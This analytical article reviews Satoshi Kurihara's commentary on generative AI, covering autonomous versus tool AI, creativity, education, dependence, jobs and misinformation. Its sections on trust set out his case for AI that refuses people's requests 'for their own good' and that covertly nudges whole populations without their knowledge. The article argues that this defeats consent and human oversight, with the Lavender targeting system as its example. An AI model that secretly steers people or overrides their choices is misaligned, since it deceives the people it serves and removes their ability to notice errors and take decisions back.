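# Satoshi Kurihara's commentary on generative AI and ChatGPT in Japanese media

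## Who Satoshi Kurihara is and how he describes AI

Satoshi Kurihara (栗原聡) is a Japanese AI researcher and a professor at Keio University's Faculty of Science and Technology. Since January 2023 he has explained generative AI to the Japanese public on television, in magazine interviews and in essays. Generative AI learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images or other content. Its best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Kurihara's commentary covers creativity, schooling, jobs, false information, the control of AI and Japan's direction. Nearly all of it is based on a distinction he drew before ChatGPT existed, between AI that people use as a tool and AI that chooses its own actions to achieve a purpose people have set.

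At Keio, Kurihara directs a research centre for coexistence (共生) with AI, by which he means a society where self-directing AI lives and works alongside people as a trusted partner. The centre draws its researchers from engineering, economics, medicine, information studies and law, and it asks companies to send staff. On its website, under the heading *人とAIとの共生社会実現を目指して* ("Towards a society in which people and AI coexist"), the centre says it aims to move from tools to AI with autonomy, initiative and even a mind. It was already holding regular study meetings in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Kurihara himself researches the architecture of such systems, meaning the overall design by which a machine perceives, decides and acts. When he tells an audience that the age of AI tools is ending, he may still be right, but he is not a disinterested observer, because his centre exists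 to bring that change about.

Kurihara became the twentieth president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society with about 6,000 members, on 28 June 2024. Journalists often introduce him by this title, which he no longer holds. JSAI's list of past presidents gives no end date for his term, but the society has published the inaugural address of a successor, Yoichi Motomura, from its fortieth year, 2026. Every president since 2004 has stepped down in June after two years, so the handover probably took place on 29 June 2026, the date JSAI (2026) gives for its annual general meeting.

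Kurihara has also written for general readers in two books published by KADOKAWA. *AI ni wa dekinai* ("What AI Cannot Do"), which was on sale by late 2024, covers the limits of present AI and the possibilities of the next generation. The second book, on AI ethics, is a collection he edited and co-wrote with researchers from a range of specialities. It has twelve contributors, and each chapter is about 10,000 Japanese characters long. In *AI Ethics*, Kurihara (2026) introduced the book in April 2026 as a set of problem statements and "merely a starting point". He compiled it partly because of concerns about autonomous weapons and AI dependence, in which people hand their thinking to AI until their own ability declines and they need the AI more. His worry about AI dependence had grown since the previous year.

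### The media record

Kurihara's commentary began on television on 27 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when he appeared on *World Business Satellite*, TV Tokyo's business news programme, in a feature on the rapid evolution of AI and its approaching risks. He also joined an online discussion of ChatGPT that followed. On 18 April he was a guest on *Hodo 1930*, on the satellite channel BS-TBS, for an episode titled "Can humanity coexist with AI?". He took part in a TV Tokyo online event on 30 June. On 2 July, TV Asahi's *Sunday Station* featured him in a report on TEZUKA2023, a project to make a new episode of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Black Jack* with the help of generative AI.

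Longer interviews followed. The magazine *IT Hihyo* ("IT Criticism") published one in three parts, on how people and AI will interact, how AI changes humanity, and what might come after generative AI. Its position in the Keio centre's news list suggests that it appeared between July 2023 and February 2024. The best-known theme of a later interview, FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Japan will be a grand testing ground*, is Japan's readiness to accept robots. The English version is undated, but the interview is most likely from the last weeks of 2024. Its writer says that Demis Hassabis won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "this year" and mentions Australia's restriction on social media for children under 16, which the Australian parliament passed at the end of that November.

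Kurihara's essay *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The true nature of AI-threat theories, and the coexistence of people and AI") appeared in a journal of Japan's communications ministry, apparently in 2021, since it describes a television event of late 2019 as having taken place the year before last. His *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* (official English title *Social Transformation Emerged by the Symbiosis between Humans and AI*) appeared in the same journal in 2024. *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* ("Thoughts on AI's transformation of people and on security") followed in May 2026 in the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese body that deals with export controls on sensitive technology.

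These sources vary in how reliably they show Kurihara's views. Much of the record consists of broadcasts or paywalled articles. Producers write a programme's title, so it shows what they asked Kurihara but not how he answered. The FRIDAY interview includes his answers, but the English translation is poor. In the headline, a leading researcher "asks" the words "AI can't do it", which is almost certainly the misplaced title of Kurihara's book. Later, he seems to predict that the convenience of ChatGPT will make more and more people think for themselves. He offers this as an explanation of how AI will widen the gap between people, which makes sense only if fewer people think for themselves, as he writes in 2026. The essays present his views at length in his own words, with the reasoning that interviewers tend to cut, so they are the better guide where they overlap with the translated interview.

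### A knife that picks its own blade

Tool-type AI (道具型AI) is Kurihara's term for AI that does only what a person decides to use it for. In the 2024 essay, Kurihara compares it to the multi-tool pocket knife that people take camping. The camper has to choose the right implement for the job, and a skilled camper will get more from the knife than a clumsy one. Likewise, the results of tool-type AI depend on the user, who can only put it to uses they can think of. Adding blades makes the knife more versatile, but it is still the same kind of thing. Kurihara therefore accepts the term "general-purpose AI" for ChatGPT only in the narrow sense that it is a tool with very general uses, which people still have to choose.

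Autonomous AI (自律型AI) would be a knife that assesses the situation and chooses the blade itself. Kurihara argues that, unlike a tool, which waits for its user, a system that acts without orders needs a purpose of its own. Living things have the purpose of staying alive, but an artificial system has to get one from its designers. That purpose must be broad if the system is to spare people from giving detailed orders. Kurihara's examples are keeping the house clean and supporting someone's work. The AI uses the broad purpose and its assessment of the situation to set concrete sub-goals, then chooses when and how to pursue each one.

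If the goal is a clean house, the owner of a tool-type machine tells it to vacuum the hall now. Without being told to vacuum, an autonomous machine would have to notice that visitors were due at six, work out that the hall mattered more than the attic, and finish before they arrived. People would still have chosen the goal, and autonomy in Kurihara's sense covers only the means. He treats an AI that rewrites its own purpose as a separate and dangerous possibility.

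Kurihara thinks such a system must do much more than choose among tools. It must react immediately to changes around it, deliberate at length, and switch between the two as the situation requires. Psychologists call these modes of thought System 1 and System 2. It must also model other minds, as people do when they guess what someone else is thinking and even how that person sees them. A system with these abilities could offer what Kurihara calls *omotenashi*, the Japanese ideal of hospitality in which a host meets a guest's need before the guest acts on it. It might also decline requests, so people would have to trust it differently from a tool, which they trust for its accuracy.

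Kurihara contrasts tool and autonomous AI more starkly in these essays than in his more technical material. Slides from KURI-LAB (2025), his laboratory at Keio, reproduce a 2019 classification that grades weapons. One grade covers machines that follow a programmed procedure and select among several preset purposes as the situation changes, but cannot handle anything their programmers did not foresee. Another grade links several such machines together, which raises the chance of unexpected events. A type named after the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, adjusts its behaviour so skilfully that it seems to have a will, although it works in much the same way as the preset kind. A far more advanced type generates its own purposes to achieve a "meta-purpose" set by people, which is very close to the definition of autonomous AI in the 2024 essay.

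Under this grading, behaviour that looks self-directed is weak evidence of autonomy, because a sophisticated preprogrammed machine would look the same from outside. A note on the slides also puts AI that coexists with people at the same level as the autonomous weapons of popular imagination. A household companion would thus need about as much autonomy as such a weapon, and much would depend on the purpose people gave each.

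### Where ChatGPT and AI agents stand

Engineers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. Kurohashi (2024), in *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか*, illustrates this process with a sentence about Japan's low birth rate. When a user types a question, the model continues the text one small piece at a time, adding each piece to the text before predicting the next.

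Kurihara similarly describes the Transformer, the type of neural network beneath ChatGPT, as a device for learning how words connect, and he finds it astonishing that this alone achieves so much. In 2024 he nevertheless classed ChatGPT as a tool, chiefly because on its own it could reason only over knowledge it had already acquired. People, he argued, keep taking in sights and voices as they think, weigh them against a goal, and can drop a plan the moment something unexpected happens. ChatGPT's knowledge is vast, so its reasoning can be formidable, but its fluency leads people to believe wrongly that it thinks as humans do.

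He added that advanced logic and mathematics were difficult for a Transformer by itself. This claim has held up poorly, since later systems with Transformers at their core do research-level mathematics, and by April 2026 Kurihara was describing AI as capable of advanced thought. His point about adapting to a live situation has held up better because it concerns a model working alone, without sensors or other software, and more knowledge does not provide these.

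Kurihara regards ChatGPT as a tool, but also as a sign that the era of tools is ending. He counts three waves of enthusiasm for AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual starting point for the field. He thinks the greatest obstacles since the second wave have been common sense and the ability to grasp a situation, and that LLMs have begun to overcome them. A machine needs this kind of background knowledge to turn "keep the house clean" into sensible sub-goals, so LLMs provide a component that autonomous AI had lacked. Kurihara pointed to researchers who were putting LLMs into robots, and to others who were turning them into agents, meaning systems in which the model plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software. In 2024 he wrote that people were using LLMs *like* autonomous agents, and he expected actual autonomous agents before long.

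In an interview with FRIDAY DIGITAL the same year, Kurihara calls AI a tool that cannot make decisions and act on its own, and says that autonomous AI will surely emerge. He says little there about the transition between the two, which his essay describes as already under way, so the interview alone makes the change seem abrupt.

Agents have since made the line harder to draw. By late 2026, an agent can take a broad instruction from a person, derive sub-goals from its purpose, choose software for each step and work for hours without further orders. But most agents still start when someone tells them to, and few watch a household or an office and step in at the right moment. Kurihara's definition combines choosing the means with taking the initiative, and agents are much further along in the first than the second. They fall between tool-type AI as he defines it and the partner he hopes for.

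Kurihara's own descriptions of AI in 2026 do not entirely fit his definition. In the May essay he still calls generative AI a tool to support people's creative work and says that its answers are plausible output from what it has learned. But he also insists that the LLM is more than another IT tool for saving time. Businesses first took it up for summaries and meeting minutes, and he points out that both are demanding intellectual work, because someone has to understand a long text or find what differing opinions have in common. Unlike a pocket knife, which leaves all of the judgement to the camper, an LLM that reads a report and picks out what matters has already made some of the judgements that Kurihara's definition reserves for the user.

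## Creativity, education and jobs

Kurihara's view of what LLMs leave for people to do follows from his account of creativity. In the 2024 essay, he argues that neither current AI nor people can create an idea from nothing. In his view, people invent by combining things they have experienced or learned in new ways.

Kurihara attributes great discoveries, which look like exceptions, to accidents. A failed experiment or unplanned event produces knowledge that nobody was looking for, and the researcher combines it with what they already know. Kurihara makes the same argument in May 2026 and adds that creation therefore needs autonomy, because someone has to be curious enough to try something without knowing how it will turn out.

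If new ideas are combinations of old ones, it matters how many old ideas people can draw on. People who brainstorm together usually know each other and can guess what the others will say. Kurihara speaks well of the office smoking room, now gone, where people from unrelated departments ran into each other. ChatGPT can draw on far more ideas than any colleague. In the interview with FRIDAY DIGITAL, he compares asking ChatGPT a question to asking tens or hundreds of millions of people, while a brainstorm has five or six. ChatGPT also replies at once, whereas a writer who sends a draft to colleagues may wait days for comments and by then no longer remember the scene clearly. Kurihara reports that creators who get replies in seconds feel their way of thinking change.

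Comparing an LLM to a crowd overstates the variety of its answers. A hundred million people would give many different answers, some of them very odd, while an LLM gives each user a plausible continuation of the question, which tends to be ordinary. Kurihara finds unexpected answers hard to get, and he advises users to give the model varied roles and situations. He would also prefer to include it as one member of a group, since he thinks a person alone with ChatGPT will not get beyond their own ability.

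He calls that ability the "ability to connect" (繋ぐ能力), the skill of joining distant ideas into a new one. He compares ideas to seeds. Anyone can join two seeds that lie close together, so the result is dull, but joining seeds that are further apart produces a fresher idea.

### The plot that the researchers thought was nonsense

Kurihara's best evidence for this comes from TEZUKA2020, a project that predates ChatGPT and set out to make a new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka. His team's system generated plot outlines and characters' faces in bulk, and professional creators picked what they could use. Some outlines were coherent and others made no sense.

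To the researchers' surprise, the creators at the production meeting immediately rejected the outlines that the researchers had found coherent and interesting, saying that anybody could have thought of them. They praised outlines that the researchers considered nonsense, and one of these became the basis of the finished manga, *Phaedo* (ぱいどん), which ran in the magazine *Morning* in February 2020. Kurihara concluded that the creators could connect ideas that seemed too far apart to his team. According to Keio University's magazine, the character designs worked in a similar way, with the system offering so many faces that the people choosing might find something they had not been looking for. In *What is science, the future, and freedom?* (2020), KIOXIA, the memory-chip maker that sponsored the project, also credits the AI's eccentric ideas with supplying the seeds of the plot.

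The episode shows fairly well that experts and laypeople want different things from a draft. It is weaker evidence that AI helped the creators. Nobody offered them plots made by shuffling cards, so a much cruder source of randomness might have worked equally well, and nobody made a second manga without AI for comparison. The people telling the story had also run or funded the project.

The creators liked the incoherent outlines, but LLMs such as ChatGPT are very good at producing coherent ones. A more fluent model could therefore be a worse source of unexpected starting ideas, unless its user steers it away from the obvious ones.

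For TEZUKA2023, the *Black Jack* project, Kurihara's laboratory built a tool on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Works* (2024), the magazine of the Recruit Works Institute, describes the process. Five teams wrote plots with the tool, and project members picked one that felt like *Black Jack* and contained an unexpected suggestion from the AI. People revised it, asked the AI for extra episodes or a different ending, and revised it again. The AI also supplied the theme, an artificial heart under an AI's control. Makoto Tezuka, a film director and Osamu Tezuka's son, made the final choice of images, and two artists inked the figures.

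Tezuka, who helped lead the project, told the magazine that all five teams produced plots that felt like *Black Jack*, and that he saw no gap between people who used the tool well and people who used it badly. If the gain depends on the user's ability to connect, as Kurihara argues, there should have been a gap. Kurihara could fairly reply that professionals led all five teams, and that imitating a famous series takes less of a leap than inventing one. Still, this is the better documented of the two projects, and it suggests that a good tool can even out differences between users, at least when the target is familiar. Tezuka did find the AI limited in handling the timing between panels that keeps a manga moving, which he thinks a director learns by experience and can hardly turn into data.

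### Can only people discover?

In the FRIDAY interview, Kurihara says that today's AI can answer people's questions, but that only humans can make discoveries and inventions. His essay of the same year is more optimistic about AI's creative potential. If creators find novelty by combining distant ideas, a system with an enormous store of ideas has an enormous number of possible combinations. He thinks it quite likely that AI will make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050, the target of one research initiative, and he calls it a matter of time before AI overtakes people in creative work. The two statements are compatible if the first describes only the AI of 2024. In May 2026 he still held that AI which learns from data cannot create from nothing or produce anything beyond the range of what it has learned.

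Six months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes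 and Lean* (2026).

This refutes the claim that "only humans discover", even allowing for Alpöge's share of the work. Kurihara can still defend his remark about Transformers and mathematics if it is read literally, since a Lean checker is outside help.

His claim about connecting is harder to judge. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports his own checks of the proof and offers a draft guide for human readers, with a census of the published results that the Lean version uses. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that follow from theorems in the literature, so a good deal of the material already existed. But proving the main inequality doesn't sound much like putting two known ideas side by side. Rubinstein's draft reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses,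 proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for what is missing.

It can still be called connecting, since every proof moves from accepted statements to a new one by permitted steps. But that is true of all mathematics, whoever finds it, so in this broad sense the claim is safe but no longer sets a limit on AI. It never separated machines from people either, because Kurihara says neither can create from nothing. The remaining difference is accident and the curiosity that leads to it. That difference is shrinking too, because AI systems that search for proofs produce many failed attempts and use them to decide what to try next. Still, a human posed the Riemann hypothesis, and Kurihara's advice that people should know what they want AI to do has held up better than his statements about AI's limits.

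### Sandpits, novels and screens

If people's part in creative work is making connections, adults should protect the conditions in which children learn to make them. Kurihara thinks this ability is declining, especially among young people who depend heavily on the internet. He means ordinary skills, such as seeing a thing from several sides and following the context of what someone says. Children learn these mostly outside lessons.

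Kurihara believes that playing in a sandpit develops the brain's networks for thinking because the child uses all the senses at once in a complicated world that responds. YouTube, however varied, mainly gives the child something to look at. Face-to-face life also forces people to deal with others they dislike, whom they can cut off online. Long books teach readers to follow an argument and read between the lines. He recommends that adults read novels and philosophy rather than business books because he thinks being moved by a book exercises the brain. In May 2026 he complained that children who want to play outside are shut out of parks and schoolyards, and that schools still rely on cramming.

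He suspects that giving primary-school pupils devices and too much computer instruction harms the ability to connect more than it helps. When FRIDAY's interviewer raised Australia's restriction on social media for under-16s, he agreed entirely and added that the internet is useful for work and people need not use it for anything else. In April 2026, Kurihara wrote that Japan has an accelerator for AI but hardly discusses brakes in education.

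The 2024 essay cites no research for these claims. It is plausible that active play engages more of a child than a video does, but Kurihara gives no way of testing the much more specific claim that it produces adults who are better at joining distant ideas. The term "devices" is also broad, since a pupil can use the same tablet to watch videos or answer questions. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, notes that the effects of AI can differ with a child's age and the skill being developed. That is a reason to treat primary school separately, as Kurihara does, but it doesn't settle what the rule should be.

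### The loop of AI dependence

Kurihara's worry about AI dependence starts from the effects of older machines. People who drive everywhere have weaker legs, calculators have eroded mental arithmetic, and software that converts phonetic spelling into Chinese characters has left many Japanese people less able to write the characters by hand. He doesn't see these as bad trade-offs, because people can do more with the machines than they could before, and civilisation has advanced on that basis.

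Kurihara argues that people hand over thinking itself to LLMs, and that someone who stops reading long documents gets worse at reading them and relies on the AI even more. He considers it obvious that people will end up leaving everything to AI. He expects a very small group to use AI well and create more and more value with it, while most people become dependent on it to some degree.

Kurihara's calculator comparison is less worrying than he suggests, because a calculator is nearly always right and its users rarely need the skill they have lost. An LLM can make mistakes that only a competent reader notices. The loop is most dangerous when users need the ability they have lost to check the answer.

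Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence on AI in education in November 2026. Their repository held 1,686 papers, of which 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Handing work over to AI often hurt students' learning. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Beginners in Canada who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the solution. American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they next wrote without it.

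Students who used AI to explain material or guide their practice generally did better, though results were mixed. In two American studies, college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn an unfamiliar subject scored higher on later tests taken without AI. In one of those studies, the students who learned most were better at prompting the chatbot and checking its output, which is roughly what Kurihara would predict.

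The first step of the loop does occur with one way of using AI, but it is avoidable. The review does not support Kurihara's word "obvious". It can't rule out his fear either, because the loop develops over years and the follow-up tests that found lasting gains came only three days to a week later. Most of the newer studies also involve students past school age, while Kurihara worries most about children. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more even when they learned no more than they did without it, which should trouble him because people who are becoming dependent may not feel it.

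The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu (2026) has seen both of Kurihara's groups among professional players. In *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"), he writes that nearly all professionals now use AI in some way, many of them to prepare for games. Even experienced players become prone to mistakes when an opponent plays a move they haven't prepared for, which Habu compares to stepping out of a helicopter at 1,000 metres with orders to climb from there. He says players who bring their own questions to AI may learn in half a year what used to take five years, and he declines to conclude that AI weakens thinking. He recommends that players master the reasoning behind a good move as well as the move itself, which is more practical advice than a general warning about dependence.

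### Gears, motors and Roman slaves

Kurihara told FRIDAY that organisations adopt AI to save on labour costs, and that office workers are now losing jobs, although people once expected manual workers to lose theirs first. He gives the example of judges, saying that if they only apply past precedents, they might as well be AIs. But a judge also has to establish the facts and decide which precedent fits.

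In the essays, Kurihara compares a worker who gets through assigned tasks without much thought to a gear, which turns because something else drives it. He says AI will take that worker's job and that people must become motors instead. He expects employers to stop rewarding the effort of gathering data and start rewarding the conclusions people draw from it.

This is hard to reconcile with his own account of dependence. In the May essay, he argues that people who stop reading lose the ability to read, then says that people need only use their brains to evaluate what AI produces and act on it. Junior staff have traditionally learned to judge reports by compiling many of them. If AI takes over that work, Kurihara needs to explain where the motors will come from.

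The economist Hiroaki Miyamoto (2026) of Hitotsubashi University reviews the employment evidence in *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* ("Will people lose their jobs as AI advances?"). He partly agrees with Kurihara about office work, since more American companies are cutting white-collar staff and citing AI, even while business is good. But he prefers to count tasks rather than occupations, because AI usually takes over part of a job. One study that counted tasks lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk of automation from 38% to 9%. That study predates ChatGPT, so the lower figure is only limited reassurance now.

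The studies Miyamoto collects suggest that AI narrows the gap between users, contrary to Kurihara's view. Call-centre staff with an AI assistant handled about 15% more cases per hour, and the least experienced improved most. Among 453 professionals given writing tasks, those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and wrote better, and the weakest writers gained most. Tokyo taxi drivers spent about 7% less time driving empty when an AI system predicted where passengers would be. Inexperienced drivers raised their sales by 14%, while veterans gained little.

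These results don't refute Kurihara outright. All three studies measured people while they had access to the AI, on tasks with a known standard of good work, whereas he is talking about who will produce something new. Many of the professionals in the writing study also submitted ChatGPT's text almost unchanged, so the gap in output shrank without anyone necessarily becoming a better writer, which is how dependence would look in its early stages. Still, he presents the widening gap as a certainty, while the direct evidence so far suggests that AI narrows it.

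Japan's problem may be less a shortage of jobs than a mismatch between workers and jobs. Masashi Santo of the Mitsubishi Research Institute told *Works* that the institute expects the country to be short of 1.9 million workers in 2035, but to have too many clerical staff and too few professionals and technicians. By then, generative AI could do tasks equal to the work of 4.6 to 9.3 million people. The forecast dates from September 2023, before AI agents could work for hours unaided, so it may well understate the effect. Miyamoto explains that the mismatch would hurt because Japanese workers change jobs less easily than workers elsewhere, and those who lose a job struggle to find another. A surplus clerk does not become an engineer just because engineers are scarce. Telling that clerk to become a motor puts the whole burden on the individual, when retraining and easier movement between employers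 would solve much of the problem.

Miyamoto also has an answer to the remark about judges. He suggests that some jobs may stay with people because the public wants a person in them, regardless of what machines can do. He calls these "nostalgic jobs", a term from the economist Anton Korinek, and his examples include judges.

Kurihara ends the FRIDAY interview on a cheerful note, predicting that people will do as they like once autonomous AI does the tedious work. He says Roman philosophy and art flourished because slaves did what the Romans did not want to do. In his essay of the same year, he had warned against expecting a life of ease, because people need hardship and obstacles to move forward. The comparison also ignores ownership. The Romans who had this leisure owned the slaves, whereas a clerk replaced by an employer's AI would have free time but no income. It is also an odd comparison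 for Kurihara, who wants autonomous AI to be a trusted partner that can refuse a request.

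## False information and letting AI decide

Kurihara wants people to have an AI partner they can trust, partly because he thinks they can no longer cope with the internet alone. In the 2024 essay, he traces the problem of false information to human perception, which evolved to deal with physical objects. He proposes a personal AI that chooses what each person reads, then AI advice on public decisions, and finally AI that steers people without their noticing.

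### An apple and a clipped quotation

The argument starts from affordance, a psychology term for an action that an object offers to someone who perceives it. A chair offers sitting and an apple offers eating, but an apple's green skin also shows that it will be sour, and a brown patch shows that part of it is rotten. Someone who can read these signs leaves the apple alone, while someone who can't will bite into it, taste the sourness and know better next time.

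Information has no colour or texture, so people need context to know how to respond to a message. If one sentence from a politician's speech circulates on its own, readers can react only to its surface meaning. Kurihara uses the term "embodiment of information" (情報の身体性) for the attributes that come with a message, including the standing of its source, the size of the medium, the speed and route of its spread, and its freshness. The same words can have more force coming from a large broadcaster than from a stranger. People cannot sense these attributes, although they talk as if they could when they call news heavy or complain that information is crushing them.

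Kurihara thinks this mattered less when information reached people through few channels and they had time to work out the context. Now they pass on half-understood information without checking it, to others who do the same. Generative AI adds fakes that readers often cannot easily verify. In May 2026, Kurihara wrote that it was making rumour and fake news on social media worse. He had already concluded in 2024 that the internet was becoming a place people should not access directly.

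Kurihara's comparison with an apple leaves out how quickly people discover their mistakes. Someone who bites a sour apple knows within seconds, whereas someone who shares a false story usually suffers nothing and may never learn that it was false. The comparison also makes people's limited ability to spot false information look more fixed than it is. Evolution did not prepare people to read either, yet they learn to do it, and they also learn to recognise a newspaper's name or the tone of a scam.

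Material prepared for a meeting of Tottori Prefecture, in western Japan, instead blames the "attention economy", in which provocative posts and videos earn money by attracting views. It recommends "information health", meaning that people should consume a balanced diet of information and check that it is safe, as they would with food. In his essay, Kurihara does not discuss who profits from false information. If much of it is produced for money, his remedy of filtering it with AI depends heavily on who pays for the AI.

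### Labels, and a companion to read them

Originator Profile is a proposed technology for showing where online information comes from. Watermarks are embedded by developers in AI-generated content to identify it. Kurihara expects such measures to help somewhat, but he also expects forgers to fake the watermarks and defenders to respond, with each side adapting to the other indefinitely. He thinks these measures also won't solve the underlying problem, because people already have more information than they can examine.

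Some gaps would remain even with better technology. A genuine source can still be wrong. An accurate label on a clipped quotation would identify who published the clip but would not restore the rest of the speech. An image without a watermark might be a photograph, or it might come from a generator that doesn't add one.

Kurihara's own remedy still depends on something like these labels. Once the internet can preserve the attributes of information, he argues, an autonomous AI could read them for a person. He imagines everyone carrying one as a companion, and these companions cooperating to decide what to pass on. Unlike existing recommendation systems, which filter for what a user already likes, the companion would look for varied material that might lead to new ideas.

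This division of labour is sensible, since software can check a thousand labels without fatigue. However, a good forgery could fool the companion, and might fool millions of companions at once. In Kurihara's terms, a message from a trusted companion would also have an unusually large "body", so its errors would easily become fixed beliefs. Users who see only vetted information would get little practice at vetting it themselves. The instruction "varied" is also not neutral, because someone has to decide whether an article doubting a vaccine counts as variety or as false information.

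### Cells, drivers and citizens

Kurihara doubts that humanity can solve problems such as climate change and war without help, because what is good for individuals and what is good for society rarely coincide. One of his examples in the 2024 essay is Autopilot, the driving system in Tesla's cars. He reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has never formally apologised for its accidents, on the grounds that it makes society as a whole safer. Delaying the system until it was nearly perfect would spare its victims but give up the wider benefit. Similarly, a surgeon operating on a stomach kills the cells they cut in order to save the patient.

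Kurihara thinks the whole normally takes priority over its parts, just as all of a body's cells die if the body does. But he says society cannot ignore individuals, since it consists of what they do, and that it is hard to say how much weight they should get. For most of history, only a few rulers could see society as a whole. Now anyone can watch news of a war between states, then footage of its individual victims, and try to influence both society and individuals through social media. Politicians hesitate to adopt policies that would abandon many people, even when society needs those policies. Kurihara argues that an autonomous AI could propose drastic measures without that hesitation while still considering individual interests. A tool-type AI's proposals, by contrast, might reflect its user's will.

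The examples give the argument little support. Musk's defence depends on Autopilot preventing more harm than it causes, and Kurihara gives no accident figures. Surgery differs from policy because cells have no wishes and the patient who loses them benefits, whereas the citizens who lose from a policy have lives of their own and the gain goes to other people. Kurihara's research centre comes close to making this objection on its website, which describes society as a concept without substance that emerges from people's activities, and gives the leading role to the people. He can hold both views if society matters only because people's lives depend on it, but then the AI has to weigh some people against others, and the surgery example doesn't show how.

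Suppose the designers of an autonomous AI tell it to secure Japan's long-term stability, and it recommends closing hospitals in shrinking villages to pay for care in the cities. That recommendation depends on how much weight the system gives to villagers' longer journeys. Either the designers set that weight or they left the system to work it out, so taking away the user's influence increases theirs. Kurihara accepts that the first designers will shape how AI later develops, and he asks for caution, but he does not say who should choose them or how the villagers could object. He wants to avoid political hesitation, but some of it exists because people who stand to lose from a decision can vote.

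### The parent and the Buddha

Kurihara wants people to trust autonomous AI to act for their sake and not exploit them, even when it refuses a request. He illustrates this trust with a child who is hot in a park on a summer day and asks for juice. There is no danger of heatstroke, and the parent refuses because too many sweet drinks are bad for the child's health. A tool would fetch the juice, and people would stop using one that refused.

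He expects this trust to take time to develop. People would accept the AI's judgement on easy problems, find that things turned out well, and move on to harder ones until it became normal to delegate complex decisions. He considers this essentially different from coercion because people would choose to follow the AI. He notes that smartphones already direct much of what people do.

A parent decides for a child who cannot yet judge, and gives up that authority as the child grows. Kurihara describes no comparable point at which adults would no longer need the AI to decide for them. A parent at least refuses openly, so the child can protest.

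In his other model, AI would guide people secretly. In the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the Monkey King Sun Wukong flies to what he thinks is the end of the world and finds pillars that turn out to be the Buddha's fingers. Kurihara thinks the story's one flaw is that the Buddha reveals himself. If he had stayed hidden, people could have lived as they pleased while he watched over them and occasionally intervened to keep the world stable. AI might do the same through nudges, which change people's behaviour without forcing them. Humanity could then solve its global problems, though Kurihara admits that people would only believe they had done so by their own efforts.

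This is incompatible with the free choice that is supposed to separate trust from coercion. People cannot agree to follow guidance they don't know they are receiving. A public could knowingly authorise an AI to nudge it within published limits, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, but then it would know about the Buddha, which Kurihara wants to avoid. Secrecy would also undermine his account of how trust grows, because people who think they solved a problem themselves have no reason to trust the AI more.

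Kurihara answers that the important thing is active intervention, whether or not people notice it. He also says propaganda is the same technique put to bad use. People who don't notice the intervention can't tell whether it is propaganda or a good use of the technique.

### Lavender and the lapse of human checks

Kurihara himself provides the best evidence against this way of building trust. In May 2026, he described Lavender, a system that Israeli military intelligence developed to analyse data on tens of thousands of Gaza's residents and list those likely to belong to Hamas or other armed groups. He says that people checked every name at first, but the system kept producing huge numbers of names and seemed reasonably accurate, so they relied on it more and more and eventually stopped checking. He notes that this may have increased civilian deaths from mistaken bombing.

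*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, made the story public in April 2024. The Guardian's report from the same day, *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), cites intelligence sources who said the system had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. According to a passage from the +972 investigation that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, writes that the army used Lavender this way despite a known error rate of 10%.

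These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the Israeli military disputes them. According to The Conversation, it denies using AI to identify operatives and calls Lavender "simply a database". If the sources are right, they support Kurihara's main point but correct two details. Humans still checked the names, though barely, and the army approved the reduced checking, so gradual habit only partly explains it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

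Users who check a system less because they find it accurate enough are following the path that Kurihara recommended in 2024. He could reply that Lavender was a tool whose users trusted its accuracy, whereas he wants people to trust an AI's goodwill. That difference is real, but the danger remains. The officers who trusted Lavender were not the people harmed by its mistakes. Similarly, an AI that advised a government could satisfy most citizens and keep gaining public trust while a minority were harmed by its errors.

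Trusting AI differs from depending on it if people can still discover that their trust was misplaced and take the decision back. Kurihara wants people to keep that ability. In the 2024 essay he calls for sound judgement of what AI suggests, and expects that people may have to make painful decisions about humanity's survival based on its proposals. But he wants AI's help most with problems that people cannot solve alone, where its advice is hardest to check and the results may take decades to appear. A long record of good advice on easy problems is poor evidence that AI's advice on these harder ones is sound.

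In the subtitle of his 2026 book on AI ethics, Kurihara asks whether AI can build a relationship of trust with humans. When introducing the book, he does not say how such trust should work. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that how far people can trust AI will depend on the quality of oversight. This oversight includes testing systems before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

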